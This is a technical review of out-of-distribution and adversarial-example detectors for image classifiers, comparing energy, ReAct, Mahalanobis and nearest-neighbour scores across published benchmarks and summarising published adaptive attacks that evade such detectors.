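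If a three-class classifier gives one input the logits (10, 0, 0) and another (3, −7, −7), both have a top probability of 99.99% because the gaps between their logits are the same. Their energies, however, are about −10 and −3. In the identity log(maxᵢ pᵢ) = z_max + E(x), raising every logit by 7 adds 7 to z_max and subtracts 7 from E(x), so the top probability doesn't change. The softmax therefore loses any information in the overall level of the logits, as does ODIN's temperature step, which uses only the gaps.

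The example shows that energy can separate inputs that softmax cannot, but not that unfamiliar inputs have lower logits. Liu and colleagues argue that training lowers the energy of familiar data and that energy is therefore theoretically aligned with how common an input is. This seems too strong, because the usual training loss, −log of the probability given to the correct class, is the same for logits of (10, 0, 0) and (3, −7, −7). In principle, a network could add the same amount, however large, to all of an input's logits without changing its loss or label, so its energy could take any value. The loss therefore doesn't guarantee that energy tracks familiarity, and whether it tends to do so in networks as people train them needs testing.

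In an example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 photograph and a house number from SVHN had top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11. Switching a CIFAR-10 classifier from softmax to energy raised the average detection rate over six unfamiliar datasets from 49.0% to 67.0%, but the average AUROC only from 90.9% to 91.9%. On pictures of textures, the detection rate rose from 40.7% to 47.2% while the AUROC fell from 88.5% to 85.2%, so which score is better depends on where the operator sets the threshold.

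The gain was smaller with a CIFAR-100 classifier, from 19.6% to 26.4%. ODIN averaged slightly less than energy in these tests, at 64.3% on CIFAR-10 and 25.4% on CIFAR-100. Energy is also simpler to use, because only the threshold needs tuning. Liu and colleagues leave the temperature T at 1 because raising it worsened the results.

### Clipping unusually large activations

Unfamiliar images can still produce large logits, and Sun, Guo and Li (2021), in *ReAct*, trace many of these to a few units in the last hidden layer. On familiar images, the average activation is about the same for every unit. On unfamiliar ones it varies much more from unit to unit, with some very high values. ReAct caps every activation at a constant c before computing the logits:

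h̄ⱼ = min(hⱼ, c)

Suppose a logit is the sum of three activations. A familiar image with activations 0.9, 0.8 and 1.0 has a logit of 2.7, and an unfamiliar one with 0.3, 0.2 and 4.0 has a logit of 4.5. Capping each activation at c = 1 leaves the first logit at 2.7 and lowers the second to 1.5. The detector then computes the energy from these logits.

Sun, Guo and Li tested capping on a classifier for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, with four unfamiliar sets that shared no classes with ImageNet: plants and animals from iNaturalist, scenes from SUN and Places, and textures. Capping raised the energy score's average detection rate from 41.6% to 68.6% and its average AUROC from 86.2% to 93.0%. The detection rate rose most on iNaturalist, from 44.3% to 79.6%, and least on textures, from 46.3% to 52.7%. With a CIFAR-10 classifier, the average detection rate rose by less than three points.

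The cap has to be reasonably well chosen. The chosen cap is higher than 90% of familiar activations. A cap higher than only 65% of them reduced the detection rate to 25.4%, well below the rate without a cap. The 90% cap lowers the classifier's accuracy from 75.1% to 73.8%, but a system can avoid this by using the capped network only for detection and the original one to label accepted images.

### Distance to the class means

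Other detectors skip the logits and work on the features directly. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean feature vector μ_c of each class's training images and one covariance matrix Σ for all the classes. With f(x) for the features of an input, the score is

M(x) = max_c [ −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c) ]

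This score is minus the squared Mahalanobis distance to the closest class mean, and the detector rejects inputs with low scores. The matrix Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to deviations in directions where the features of familiar inputs vary little. Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances 4 and 0.25. If one input differs from the mean by 2 in only the first feature and another differs by 2 in only the second, both are at the same Euclidean distance from the mean, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are 4/4 = 1 and 4/0.25 = 16.

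The justification is that a softmax classifier's features might be roughly Gaussian. If the features of each class followed a Gaussian distribution and all classes had the same covariance, the class probabilities given the features would have exactly the form of a softmax classifier. That form doesn't prove the features are Gaussian, because other distributions can also lead to it. As indirect support, Lee and colleagues assigned each test image to the class with the nearest mean, which was about as accurate as the softmax.

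They add two refinements. One changes the input slightly to raise M(x), much as ODIN does for the softmax score. The other computes M at several layers and adds the results, with weights that a logistic regression learns from examples. With a CIFAR-10 classifier and house numbers as the unfamiliar data, the refinements contribute most of the improvement:

| Detector | AUROC | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
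| Softmax | 89.9 | 32.5 |
| ODIN | 96.7 | 86.6 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer only | 93.9 | 54.5 |
| Mahalanobis with input change | 98.3 | 92.3 |
| Mahalanobis with several layers | 98.4 | 91.5 |
| Mahalanobis with both | 99.1 | 96.4 |

Lee and colleagues propose the same score for detecting adversarial examples, reasoning that an altered image, like an unfamiliar one, should have features far from those of every class. They fitted the layer weights on a tenth of the test images and altered copies of them, and tested on the rest. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC against Carlini and Wagner's attack was 95.8%, compared with 82.2% for local intrinsic dimensionality. When they fitted the weights only on images from the fast gradient sign method, the AUROC was 93.9% against Carlini and Wagner's attack but 78.1% against DeepFool. Kernel density combined with softmax confidence transferred far worse to other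 attacks. Fitted in the same way, it had an AUROC of 16.2% against the iterative attack, so it usually rated the clean image as more suspicious than the altered one.

These attacks are all fixed, so the results give little evidence of how well the detector would work against an attacker who also tries to keep M(x) high. The framework is unified mainly in its formula, because the best results for unfamiliar images and for attacks come from different layer weights, each fitted to examples of that problem.

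### Tuning on the data used for the test

Every detector here needs a threshold, which can be set using familiar data alone. Other settings are harder to choose without examples of what the detector should reject. Liang and colleagues chose T and ε using 1,000 images held out from each unfamiliar set, then tested on the rest of that set. Lee and colleagues likewise tuned their detector on 1,000 familiar and 1,000 unfamiliar images for each pair of datasets.

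In the second case, the logistic regression is in effect a classifier trained to distinguish, say, CIFAR-10 photographs from house numbers. Testing it on more house numbers doesn't show how it would treat a kind of image missing from its training data. Metzen and colleagues' side network had the same advantage when they tested it on the attack it had trained on. Comparing such a detector with plain softmax also mixes the benefit of a better formula with that of extra data.

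To measure how much the extra data matters, Lee and colleagues tuned again, replacing the unfamiliar images with familiar images altered by the fast gradient sign method. These are detection rates in percent for one type of network.

| Familiar and unfamiliar data | Softmax | ODIN, tuned on unfamiliar | ODIN, tuned on altered | Mahalanobis, tuned on unfamiliar | Mahalanobis, tuned on altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
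| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 32.5 | 86.6 | 40.3 | 96.4 | 75.8 |
| CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet | 44.7 | 72.5 | 69.6 | 97.1 | 95.5 |
| CIFAR-10, LSUN | 45.4 | 73.8 | 70.0 | 98.9 | 98.1 |
| CIFAR-100, SVHN | 20.3 | 62.7 | 12.2 | 91.9 | 41.9 |
| CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet | 20.4 | 49.2 | 33.5 | 90.9 | 70.3 |
| CIFAR-100, LSUN | 18.8 | 45.6 | 31.6 | 90.9 | 56.6 |

Without unfamiliar images for tuning, the Mahalanobis score still beats softmax in every row, so the formula itself helps. But with the CIFAR-100 classifier it scores 20 to 50 points lower than it does with tuning on them, and ODIN falls below softmax on house numbers. Lee and colleagues say their method outperforms ODIN even when only ODIN has unfamiliar images to tune on. This holds for 15 of their 18 combinations of network and datasets, and the three exceptions all have house numbers as the unfamiliar data.

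Liang and colleagues concluded that the choice of tuning data hardly matters for ODIN. In their check, tuning on cropped LSUN images instead of TinyImageNet lowered the detection rate on resized TinyImageNet from 92.5% to 85.1%, still far above softmax. However, they tuned only on far data, and tuning on altered familiar images works much less well.

*Generalized ODIN* (2020) points out that the original ODIN tries 21 values of ε for every unfamiliar dataset, so each test uses the value that works best for it. The new method chooses ε without unfamiliar data and has the network learn a counterpart to the temperature. Learning this counterpart changes the training, so the method no longer suits a classifier that is already trained.

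Some detectors are trained or tuned on artificial examples instead of real unfamiliar data. The abnormality module trains on distorted familiar inputs, and Sun, Guo and Li chose their cap by testing seven candidates on images of random noise. That cap was also the best of the seven on the real unfamiliar sets. Softmax and energy scores need no such examples, so their results are easier to interpret.

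### Distance to the nearest training examples

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, avoid assuming any shape for the features. They ran a statistical test on each class and found that the features were not Gaussian. Their detector scales every feature vector to length 1 and measures the distance from a new input to its k-th nearest training example:

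z = f(x) / ‖f(x)‖,  r_k(x) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

The detector rejects the input if r_k is too large. It uses k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and k = 1,000 for ImageNet, chosen after trying ten values, and sets the threshold using only familiar data.

The scaling matters because familiar images tend to have longer feature vectors, so even two familiar images can be far apart. Two familiar vectors of length 10 at an angle of 60° are 10 apart, while an unfamiliar vector of length 3, at 80° to a familiar one of length 10, is only 9.9 away from it. After scaling to length 1, the distances are 1.00 and 1.29, so the unfamiliar vector is farther away. In one ImageNet test, scaling raised the detection rate by 61 points.

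A theorem in the paper links the rule to the best possible one. If k training examples lie within a small distance of an input, familiar data must be dense there, so a threshold on r_k acts as a threshold on an estimate of that density. The link to the best rule assumes that unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly over the regions where familiar ones are rare. That is reasonable when nothing is known about the unfamiliar inputs, but those that resemble familiar ones, as red peppers resemble apples, will probably lie close to them.

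The next table compares the scores on two classifiers, averaged over five unfamiliar sets for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet. All figures are percentages. The rows come from Sun, Ming and colleagues, except the one for capped energy, which comes from Sun, Guo and Li, who used the same ImageNet sets and type of network.

| Score | CIFAR-10, AUROC | CIFAR-10, detection rate | ImageNet, AUROC | ImageNet, detection rate |
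|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 90.9 | 42.3 | 82.0 | 33.1 |
| ODIN | 93.0 | 61.6 | 85.4 | 43.5 |
| Energy | 93.1 | 62.0 | 86.2 | 41.6 |
| Energy with capped activations | not comparable | not comparable | 93.0 | 68.6 |
| Mahalanobis | 86.5 | 62.1 | 55.5 | 12.6 |
| Nearest neighbours | 94.6 | 70.9 | 84.4 | 45.3 |

Nearest neighbours does best on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet it narrowly beats ODIN on average, but only because it detects 89.1% of textures and ODIN detects 49.8%. ODIN does better on the other three sets, and even plain softmax beats nearest neighbours on iNaturalist and Places. A single set can therefore decide the ranking when results are averaged over only a few, so comparisons across many more classifiers and datasets are a better basis for ranking.

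The Mahalanobis score is the least consistent. With the CIFAR-10 classifier, it detected 90.8% of house numbers but only 16.5% of scenes from Places. On ImageNet it was barely better than guessing. Sun, Ming and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of classes and more complex data, which make the Gaussian assumption less plausible. That can't be the whole explanation, because when they kept the same 1,000 classes but switched to a different kind of network, a vision transformer, the score's detection rate on iNaturalist rose from 3.0% to 82.4%. Nearest neighbours still did better there, at 92.7%.

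The paper's strongest results require a different training method, supervised contrastive learning, which trains a network to place images of the same class close together and apart from other classes. With an ImageNet network trained this way, nearest neighbours detected 61.5% of unfamiliar images, while a Mahalanobis score on the same features detected 36.8%. Unfamiliar images similar to the training data remained difficult to detect. A CIFAR-10 network trained with the contrastive method detected an average of 88.9% of images across the five usual sets, but 61.2% of those from CIFAR-100.

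The detector has to store features for the training set and search them for every input, but this adds little overhead. With a random 1% of the ImageNet training images, the detection rate was 45.7%, about the same as with all of them, and the search added almost nothing to the 7 milliseconds the classifier takes per image.

### Training on unrelated images

The outlier exposure method of Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, which fine-tunes the classifier on unrelated data, trains it to spread its probability evenly over all classes for those inputs. Liu and colleagues replace that goal with one for energy, by adding this penalty to the usual loss:

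max(0, E(x_in) − m_in)² + max(0, m_out − E(x_out))²

The penalty is zero once familiar images have energy below m_in and unrelated images have energy above m_out. Unlike the ordinary loss, it depends on the overall level of the logits, so it trains the classifier to give familiar images lower energy than unrelated ones, which ordinary training does not ensure.

Liu and colleagues took the unrelated images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a web collection, after removing every picture that also appears in the CIFAR sets. Over their six test sets, outlier exposure raised the average detection rate of softmax on CIFAR-10 from 49.0% to 91.5%, and the energy version reached 96.7%. The classifier's error rate stayed near 5%. Near data also became easier to detect, as the AUROC of energy against CIFAR-100 rose from 87% to 94%.

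The gains were smaller with a CIFAR-100 classifier. Outlier exposure detected 41.9% of unfamiliar images, and the energy version detected 52.5%. The Mahalanobis score detected 46.0% without retraining the network.

Using outside data this way is fairer than tuning on the test sets, because the unrelated images come from a separate collection. But a collection that large probably includes scenes and textures much like those in the tests. The improvement may be smaller for inputs that rarely appear on the web, such as medical scans or images from a faulty sensor.

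## Comparisons of many detectors of unfamiliar data

The papers that introduced these scores differ in their classifiers, test sets and tuning, and even the plain softmax detector gets different results from one paper to the next. With CIFAR-10 classifiers, its average detection rate was almost 7 points higher in the tests by Liu and colleagues than in those by Sun, Ming and colleagues, so a new detector's lead over this baseline depends on whose tests the baseline result comes from.

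OpenOOD, a shared test platform from 2022, fixes most of these choices in advance. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, credit it with standardising large-scale evaluation and showing that the best detector changes from one benchmark to another. OpenOOD sorts unfamiliar datasets into near and far, and reports the AUROC and an error rate at a 95% setting. It tunes detectors' settings on a separate mix of familiar and unfamiliar images, whereas ODIN's designers tuned theirs on a sample from each test set.

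*OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) adds results for nearly 40 methods on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. It also adds a "full-spectrum" test, which combines detection with generalisation, the ability to label familiar classes correctly when they look different. A detector scores lower on this test if it rejects a cartoon of a dog when the classifier is meant to recognise dogs.

Researchers who use a shared platform must still choose which classifier to attach the detectors to. Most comparisons on ImageNet use a network called ResNet-50, trained with its original method, although many classifiers in use today were trained quite differently.

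### One architecture, 56 ways of training

In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested how much a classifier's training affects the detection of unfamiliar data. They collected 56 ResNet-50 classifiers, all trained only on ImageNet but with different methods, and ran 21 detectors on each. None of the classifiers had been optimised for detection.

The eight unfamiliar sets form four groups. The two near sets contain classes similar to ImageNet's, and the three far sets include iNaturalist and textures. The "extreme" group has handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing, and the synthetic group has artificial images that imitate problems such as sensor failures.

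Krumpl and colleagues retuned the adjustable detectors for every classifier, because the default settings suit classifiers trained in the usual way. Retuning makes the comparison fairer, but it used some unfamiliar images, which a user may not have. Using these images favours detectors with settings to tune, such as nearest neighbours and ReAct.

Earlier studies found that detectors work better on more accurate classifiers, but those studies also varied the architecture or tested only a few detectors. Here the pattern holds only up to 76.2% accuracy, the level of the original ResNet-50. The rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC, on a scale from −1 to 1, is 0.38 below that level and −0.08 above it. The negative correlation is too weak to show that accuracy harms detection. The individual training methods are more informative, so the table gives their accuracy and their AUROC averaged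 over all detectors and test sets, in percent.

| Training | Accuracy | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9 | 88.9 |
| AugMix | 77.6 | 89.7 |
| AutoAugment | 77.5 | 89.5 |
| MixUp | 77.6 | 84.1 |
| Supervised contrastive | 77.4 | 79.0 |
| CutMix | 78.6 | 79.7 |
| timm A2 | 79.9 | 86.7 |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.9 | 74.3 |
| Adversarial, L-infinity budget 4/255 | 63.9 | 80.3 |

Four of these classifiers have almost the same accuracy, between 77.4% and 77.6%, but their AUROCs range from 79.0% to 89.7%. AugMix and AutoAugment distort single training images, for example by rotating them or changing their colours, and keep the label. MixUp blends two images and their labels, and CutMix pastes part of one image into another and mixes the labels in proportion. Distorting single images therefore seems not to harm detection, but mixing images can make it much worse. TorchVision 2, a recipe from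 a widely used software library, combines MixUp and CutMix with other methods. The classifier trained with it has the highest accuracy of all 56 and one of the lowest AUROCs. High accuracy doesn't require such a low AUROC, though, as the A2 recipe from another library shows.

Adversarial training with a large budget also hurt detection, while tiny budgets had almost no effect. A classifier trained to resist attacks may therefore be a worse base for detecting unfamiliar data.

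The low figure for supervised contrastive learning is an average over 21 detectors, many of which use the logits. Nearest neighbours may still work well on a network trained this way, and Sun, Ming and colleagues got their best nearest-neighbour results with such training. Since a user installs only one detector, how each detector responds to the training matters more than the average.

### Why mixed images defeat some detectors

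ReAct relies on unfamiliar images producing a few very high activations. MixUp and CutMix change this pattern by squeezing the features into a smaller range, and TorchVision 2 also leaves far more features near zero. The table gives detection rates at a false-alarm rate of 5%, with iNaturalist as the unfamiliar set.

| Training | ReAct | Largest logit |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.3% | 69.4% |
| MixUp | 59.5% | 42.3% |
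| CutMix | 41.5% | 29.1% |
| TorchVision 2 | 11.5% | 22.5% |

ReAct is clearly the better of the two on the original classifier, but on the TorchVision 2 classifier it is the worse one and only a little better than guessing. Both classifiers are ResNet-50s trained on the same images, so a reader couldn't predict this difference from the architecture's name alone.

### How far the ranking depends on the classifier

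Suppose detector A has an AUROC of 95% with one classifier and 75% with another, while detector B has 75% with the first and 95% with the second. Both detectors and both classifiers average 85%, so all the variation comes from which detector is paired with which classifier.

Krumpl and colleagues measured how much of the variation in their results each factor explains. The group of unfamiliar data explains 34%, mainly because near data is hard for every detector. The pairing of classifier and detector explains 21%, the classifier alone 10% and the detector alone only 7%. Without the near sets, the pairing explains about a third. A detector ranking published for one classifier therefore gives rather little information about how the detectors would rank on another classifier with different training.

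SCALE, which rescales activations before computing the energy, had the best average rank at 5.2 out of 21. It was still typically behind several other detectors. GRAM, which compares statistics of the activations at many layers with those of the training data, came second with 6.5. Softmax was among the lower-ranked detectors.

SCALE and ReAct performed at or near their best on the original ResNet-50, where their designers had developed them, but their results varied widely on other classifiers. GRAM was steadier, averaging only 1.7% below its result on the original ResNet-50. fDBD, which measures how close an input's features are to the borders between classes, averaged 2.2% below its original result.

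Detection performance often varied most between classifiers on the extreme and synthetic sets, which should be the easy ones. Krumpl and colleagues suggest that the last layer may have discarded the simple visual information that distinguishes such images. GRAM, which also uses earlier layers, remained fairly stable on these sets. Neither accuracy nor calibration (how well a classifier's stated probabilities match its actual success rates) reliably predicted detection performance across all the classifiers.

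### Unfamiliar images and ordinary mistakes

A detector can also give a suspicious score to a familiar image that the classifier gets wrong. Krumpl and colleagues split the familiar images into correctly labelled and mislabelled ones to see how often detectors confuse the mislabelled ones with unfamiliar images. The results are AUROC values in percent.

| Detector | Correct against unfamiliar | Mislabelled against unfamiliar | Correct against mislabelled |
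|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 90.7 | 67.7 | 84.8 |
| Nearest neighbours | 89.1 | 84.0 | 63.2 |
| GRAM | 89.7 | 89.7 | 50.0 |

GRAM separates unfamiliar images from familiar ones equally well whether the classifier labels the familiar ones correctly or not, but it is useless for finding the classifier's mistakes. Softmax, by contrast, often scores difficult familiar images like unfamiliar ones, which lowers its measured performance as a detector of unfamiliar data. This is an advantage in a system that only needs to avoid wrong labels, because the system should reject both kinds of image. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier likewise found that simple scores based on the class probabilities are best at detecting mistakes.

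### Predicting which detectors will suit a classifier

Krumpl and colleagues held the architecture and training data fixed, while Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier varied both, along with the training method. The latter used smaller datasets such as CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. They replaced the usual "near" and "far" labels with measured distances between datasets, and counted detectors as tied when the difference in their ranks was not statistically significant.

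With convolutional networks such as ResNet-50, scores based on the margin between classes did best on unfamiliar data that was similar to the training data. Scores based on the geometry of the features, including fDBD, became more competitive as the data became less similar. With vision transformers, different scores did best, mostly ones that measure how much of an image's features a simplified reconstruction fails to capture.

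The two studies agree that no detector is best for every classifier, that the best choice depends heavily on the learned features, and that accuracy alone does not explain the rankings. In the 2025 study, the link between feature geometry and detector rankings remained after controlling for performance on familiar data. In a small check with four vision transformers, Krumpl and colleagues again found that higher accuracy did not improve detection, and that detectors which reshape activations lost the most performance.

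Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier try to predict, without any unfamiliar data, which detectors will work well. They use eight measurements of neural collapse, a state in which the features of each class bunch tightly around their mean, the means spread out evenly, and the classifier's weights line up with them. Stronger collapse favours detectors that use class means or borders, while weaker collapse favours those that use gradients or the overall shape of the feature space.

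For each detector, they fitted a logistic regression that uses the eight measurements to predict whether it will be among the best detectors. They fitted these regressions on one convolutional network, VGG-13, and applied them unchanged to another, ResNet-18. They measured success by regret, the gap in performance between the best detector on the predicted shortlist and the best detector overall. The shortlist reduced average regret by 55% to 80% compared with always using the strongest single detector.

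This comparison overstates the shortlist's usefulness because it counts only whichever listed detector turns out best, and a user without unfamiliar data would have to guess which one that is. A list of several detectors also has an advantage over a single fixed choice, even if the list is mediocre. The result is promising for narrowing the options, but it doesn't yet provide a way to pick one.

### The "wrong questions" objection

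In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that detectors based on logits or features measure the wrong thing, whichever score they use. Logit-based detectors measure how unsure the classifier is about which of its classes to pick, and feature-based detectors measure how far an input is from the training data in feature space. Neither quantity shows whether the input came from a different source, and Li and colleagues see no easy fix.

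In their simplest example, a small network trained to distinguish cars from trucks confidently labelled dogs as trucks. Its confidence on dogs overlapped entirely with its confidence on real trucks, so no threshold could separate them. Distance in feature space can fail for the same reason. Another network classified aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, but its training had not required features that distinguish dogs from cats, and the Mahalanobis score detected dogs with an AUROC of only 53.7%.

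A classifier with two or three classes needs few features, so these cases are close to the worst possible. But Li and colleagues found similar failures with ImageNet, where several classifiers were as confident on pictures of striped textures as on familiar photographs. Classifiers can also have low confidence on familiar photographs that show several objects, because more than one label could apply. The AUROC for separating such photographs from ImageNet-OOD, a near set, was only around 60%. Across 14 classifiers and three unfamiliar sets, softmax detected an average of 33.5% of unfamiliar images at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

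Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The photographs with several objects were deliberately chosen to be difficult. On iNaturalist, the energy score detected about 32% of images with a ResNet-50, while Sun, Guo and Li had reported 44.3% with their ImageNet classifier, so the results depend on details of the test. A language model trained on MNLI almost completely failed to flag sentence pairs from SNLI, a dataset drawn from image captions. But SNLI uses the same three labels as MNLI, so the model could have labelled many of those pairs correctly.

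Li and colleagues tested how much information a network's features contain by training a linear classifier on them to separate familiar from unfamiliar images. Unlike an ordinary detector, this classifier was trained on examples of both, but it still made errors on near data, the unfamiliar images that most resemble familiar ones. Its error stayed above 5% even with features from the largest network they tried, which was pretrained on internet-scale data. They call this error irreducible for any detector that uses those features. That claim is too strong, because a non-linear detector might separate images that a linear one cannot.

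Li and colleagues show more convincingly that the best features to use depend on the unfamiliar data. When they kept only the directions in feature space that worked best for a given unfamiliar set, the Mahalanobis score improved by over 10 points on average. But the best directions for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and iNaturalist, so a designer who has only familiar data can't know which directions to keep.

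The same problem has a simple mathematical form. The ideal detector would rank inputs by the ratio

p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x | familiar)

Familiar data gives information only about the denominator, so the theorem behind the nearest-neighbour detector assumes that the numerator is constant where familiar inputs are rare.

Li and colleagues illustrate the gap with inputs that are single numbers. Familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0, and unfamiliar ones follow a curve of the same width centred on 2. A detector with a perfect model of the familiar data rejects numbers far from 0 in either direction and has an AUROC of 85.5%. A second detector that rejects only large numbers reaches 92.1%, although it is a very poor model of the familiar data. If the unfamiliar inputs were centred on −2 instead, the second detector would score 7.9% and the first would still score 85.5%. Choosing the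 better detector therefore requires knowing on which side the unfamiliar data lies.

Retraining doesn't remove the difficulty either. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an extra "unfamiliar" class. The extra class worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not for hamsters and mice. Outlier exposure improved detection on most test sets, but it lowered accuracy by more than 10% on images of familiar classes that looked different from the training images. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary familiar images, where Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich had found a negligible effect. The two groups used different training setups, so the loss of accuracy probably depends on how the method is applied.

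A result from Krumpl and colleagues suggests that the objection is only partly right. On the original ResNet-50, all 21 detectors did better than guessing at separating unfamiliar images from familiar ones that the classifier had mislabelled. This would be hard to explain if the scores reflected only whether the classifier was right. They seem to carry some information about where an input came from, though this may not hold for other kinds of unfamiliar data. Li and colleagues themselves accept that pretraining on many classes generally improves detection, since it gives the network more features.

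### Choosing a detector for a finished classifier

The choice of detector depends first on its purpose. If the aim is to avoid wrong labels, softmax is a sensible starting point because it also catches mistakes on familiar inputs. If the aim is to find new classes, a detector that responds less to such mistakes is better.

The choice of detector also depends on how the classifier was trained. For a network with ordinary training, Krumpl and colleagues consider the detectors that lead established benchmarks generally reliable. For one trained with strong regularisation such as MixUp or CutMix, they recommend nearest neighbours, GRAM or a variant of the Mahalanobis score. These are also the safer choice when the training method is unknown.

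Either recommendation still needs to be tested on the classifier itself, with the kinds of input it is likely to receive. For a camera that sorts food, these might include foreign objects, an empty conveyor belt and images from a faulty sensor. The test should cover several kinds because a detector that handles one may fail on another. It should also include familiar food under different lighting, to measure how many correct answers the detector would reject. The final test must exclude images used for tuning.

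If the unwanted inputs are predictable and similar to each other, training an extra class for them may work better than any of these scores. Li and colleagues doubt that anyone can collect representative examples when the inputs keep changing, as they do on a road.

The choice of detector also needs rechecking whenever the classifier changes. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning*, Gupta, Balia and colleagues (2025) tested over 450 combinations of detectors and methods for adding new classes over time. They warn that continued training can significantly alter the features a detector relies on.

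## Attacks that target the image detector as well as the classifier

In the paper that introduced their side network, Metzen and colleagues also tested an attack on the side network and the classifier together.

### Attacking with two goals at once

Their "dynamic adversary" changes the image to raise a weighted mix of two losses:

(1 − σ) · J_cls(x′, y) + σ · J_det(x′, adversarial)

J_cls is high when the classifier fails to predict the true label y, and J_det is high when the side network fails to recognise the image as adversarial. The weight σ runs from 0 to 1. At σ = 0, the attack is the same as the fixed attack. At σ = 1, only J_det matters, and the attacker can avoid detection by leaving the image unchanged. To exclude such cases, Metzen and colleagues counted only altered images that the classifier mislabelled.

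Each step combines the signs of the two gradients:

x′ₙ₊₁ = Clip( x′ₙ + α · [ (1 − σ) · sign(∇J_cls) + σ · sign(∇J_det) ] )

The step size α is 0.25 on the pixel scale of 0 to 255, a quarter of the fixed attack's step size. With σ = 0.3, a pixel value moves by the full 0.25 where the two signs agree and by 0.25 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.10 where they disagree. For any σ below 0.5, every pixel still moves in the direction that harms the classifier, but it moves less where that would set off the detector.

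On CIFAR-10, the attack could change each colour value by at most one step out of 255. At weights of 0.3 and 0.4, the side network's accuracy fell close to the 50% expected from guessing, while the classifier labelled fewer than 30% of the altered images correctly. Against fixed attacks that lowered the classifier's accuracy as much, the side network had been right more than 80% of the time.

Metzen and colleagues then retrained the side network against this attacker. In each training batch, they altered each image with a probability of one half, attacking the current side network and drawing the weight σ at random. Training settled without careful tuning, although the attack and the side network could have kept changing in response to each other. The retrained side network stayed above 70% accuracy at every value of σ.

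An accuracy of 70% on equal numbers of clean and altered images means that the detection rate exceeds the false-alarm rate by 40 points, for example 70% against 30%. That is much better than guessing, but a 30% false-alarm rate would be too high for most systems. Metzen and colleagues suggest that retraining leaves fewer images that fool both networks, and that the remaining ones are more scattered and harder to find by following gradients. If retraining helps mainly by making these images harder to find, a better search could undo the improvement.

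### Turning the detector into one more class

Instead of weighing two losses, Carlini and Wagner join the classifier and the detector into a single classifier with an extra "adversarial" class. If the classifier has N classes with logits Z_F(x)ᵢ, and Z_D(x) is the detector's raw score, positive when it considers x adversarial, the combined function G is

G(x)ᵢ = Z_F(x)ᵢ for the N ordinary classes

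G(x)_N+1 = (Z_D(x) + 1) · maxⱼ Z_F(x)ⱼ for the extra class

Suppose the largest ordinary logit is 8. A detector score of 0.5 gives the extra class a logit of 12, so G outputs the extra class. A score of −0.5 gives it a logit of 4, so G outputs the classifier's original label. This works as long as the largest ordinary logit is positive. The attacker then runs an ordinary attack on G, aiming for a wrong label among the N ordinary classes. Any image that gets such a label has fooled the classifier and passed the detector. Grosse and colleagues' classifier already has an extra class, so the attacker can target it directly.

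Multiplying by the largest logit keeps the extra class's logit on the same scale as the others, so a single value of c, the constant that weighs the loss against the distance, can work for the whole search. This is seldom possible with losses built from probabilities. With two classes, the probability is about 5,500 times more sensitive to a change in the logits when they are equal than when they are 10 apart, so a c that works in one case is useless in the other.

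Carlini and Wagner had this problem with the dropout detector, whose uncertainty score comes from probabilities. When they put the score into the same kind of function, the detector still caught 60% of the resulting images. They then left the score out, drew several random choices of switched-off units, treated each choice as a separate network, and looked for an image to which all of these networks gave the same wrong label. The uncertainty is low when the networks agree, and this attack succeeded 98% of the time.

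Kernel density needed another change. Carlini and Wagner added a penalty to the attack's loss:

max( −log K(x′) − m, 0 )

Here K is the density score and m is the median of −log K over the training images, so the penalty is zero once the altered image looks at least as typical as the median training image. The attack first produced an ordinary adversarial example and then adjusted it until it also passed the detector, so each stage could use a different c.

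Some of the defenses were much easier to defeat. Blurring an image with a 3 × 3 average is the same as adding a layer to the front of the network, and attacking the longer network took no more distortion than attacking the original. The detector that used the late patterns in MNIST images failed when the attack changed only the early ones.

### What the detectors cost the attacker

The attacks on the extra class and on Gong, Wang and Ku's separate network succeeded on every image. The table gives the average L2 distance between original and altered images, with and without each detector.

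| Detector | Images | Without detector | With detector | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 | 10% |
| Separate network | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 | 13% |
| Dropout uncertainty | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 | 80% |
| Kernel density | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 | 86% |
| Side network | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 | 34% |
| Dropout uncertainty | CIFAR-10 | no figure | 1.1 | about fivefold |

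On CIFAR-10, the extra class and the separate network raised the distance by less than 5%. Carlini and Wagner find that five of the ten methods add no robustness, three add a little, and two help only on simple datasets. They conclude that nobody has yet found a property that inherently separates adversarial images from natural ones. Such a property may still exist, but the ten methods covered most of the obvious candidates.

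The larger distance is itself some protection on MNIST, but much less on CIFAR-10. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the attacker spreads the change evenly, a distance of 2.05 on MNIST alters each pixel by about 7% of the range, and 3.81 alters it by about 14%. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that people may begin to notice a change of that size. On CIFAR-10, the side network's distance of 0.227 works out to about one step out of 255 per colour value, up from 0.8 of a step. Even dropout's distance of 1.1 comes to only five steps, and Carlini and Wagner found those images indistinguishable from the originals.

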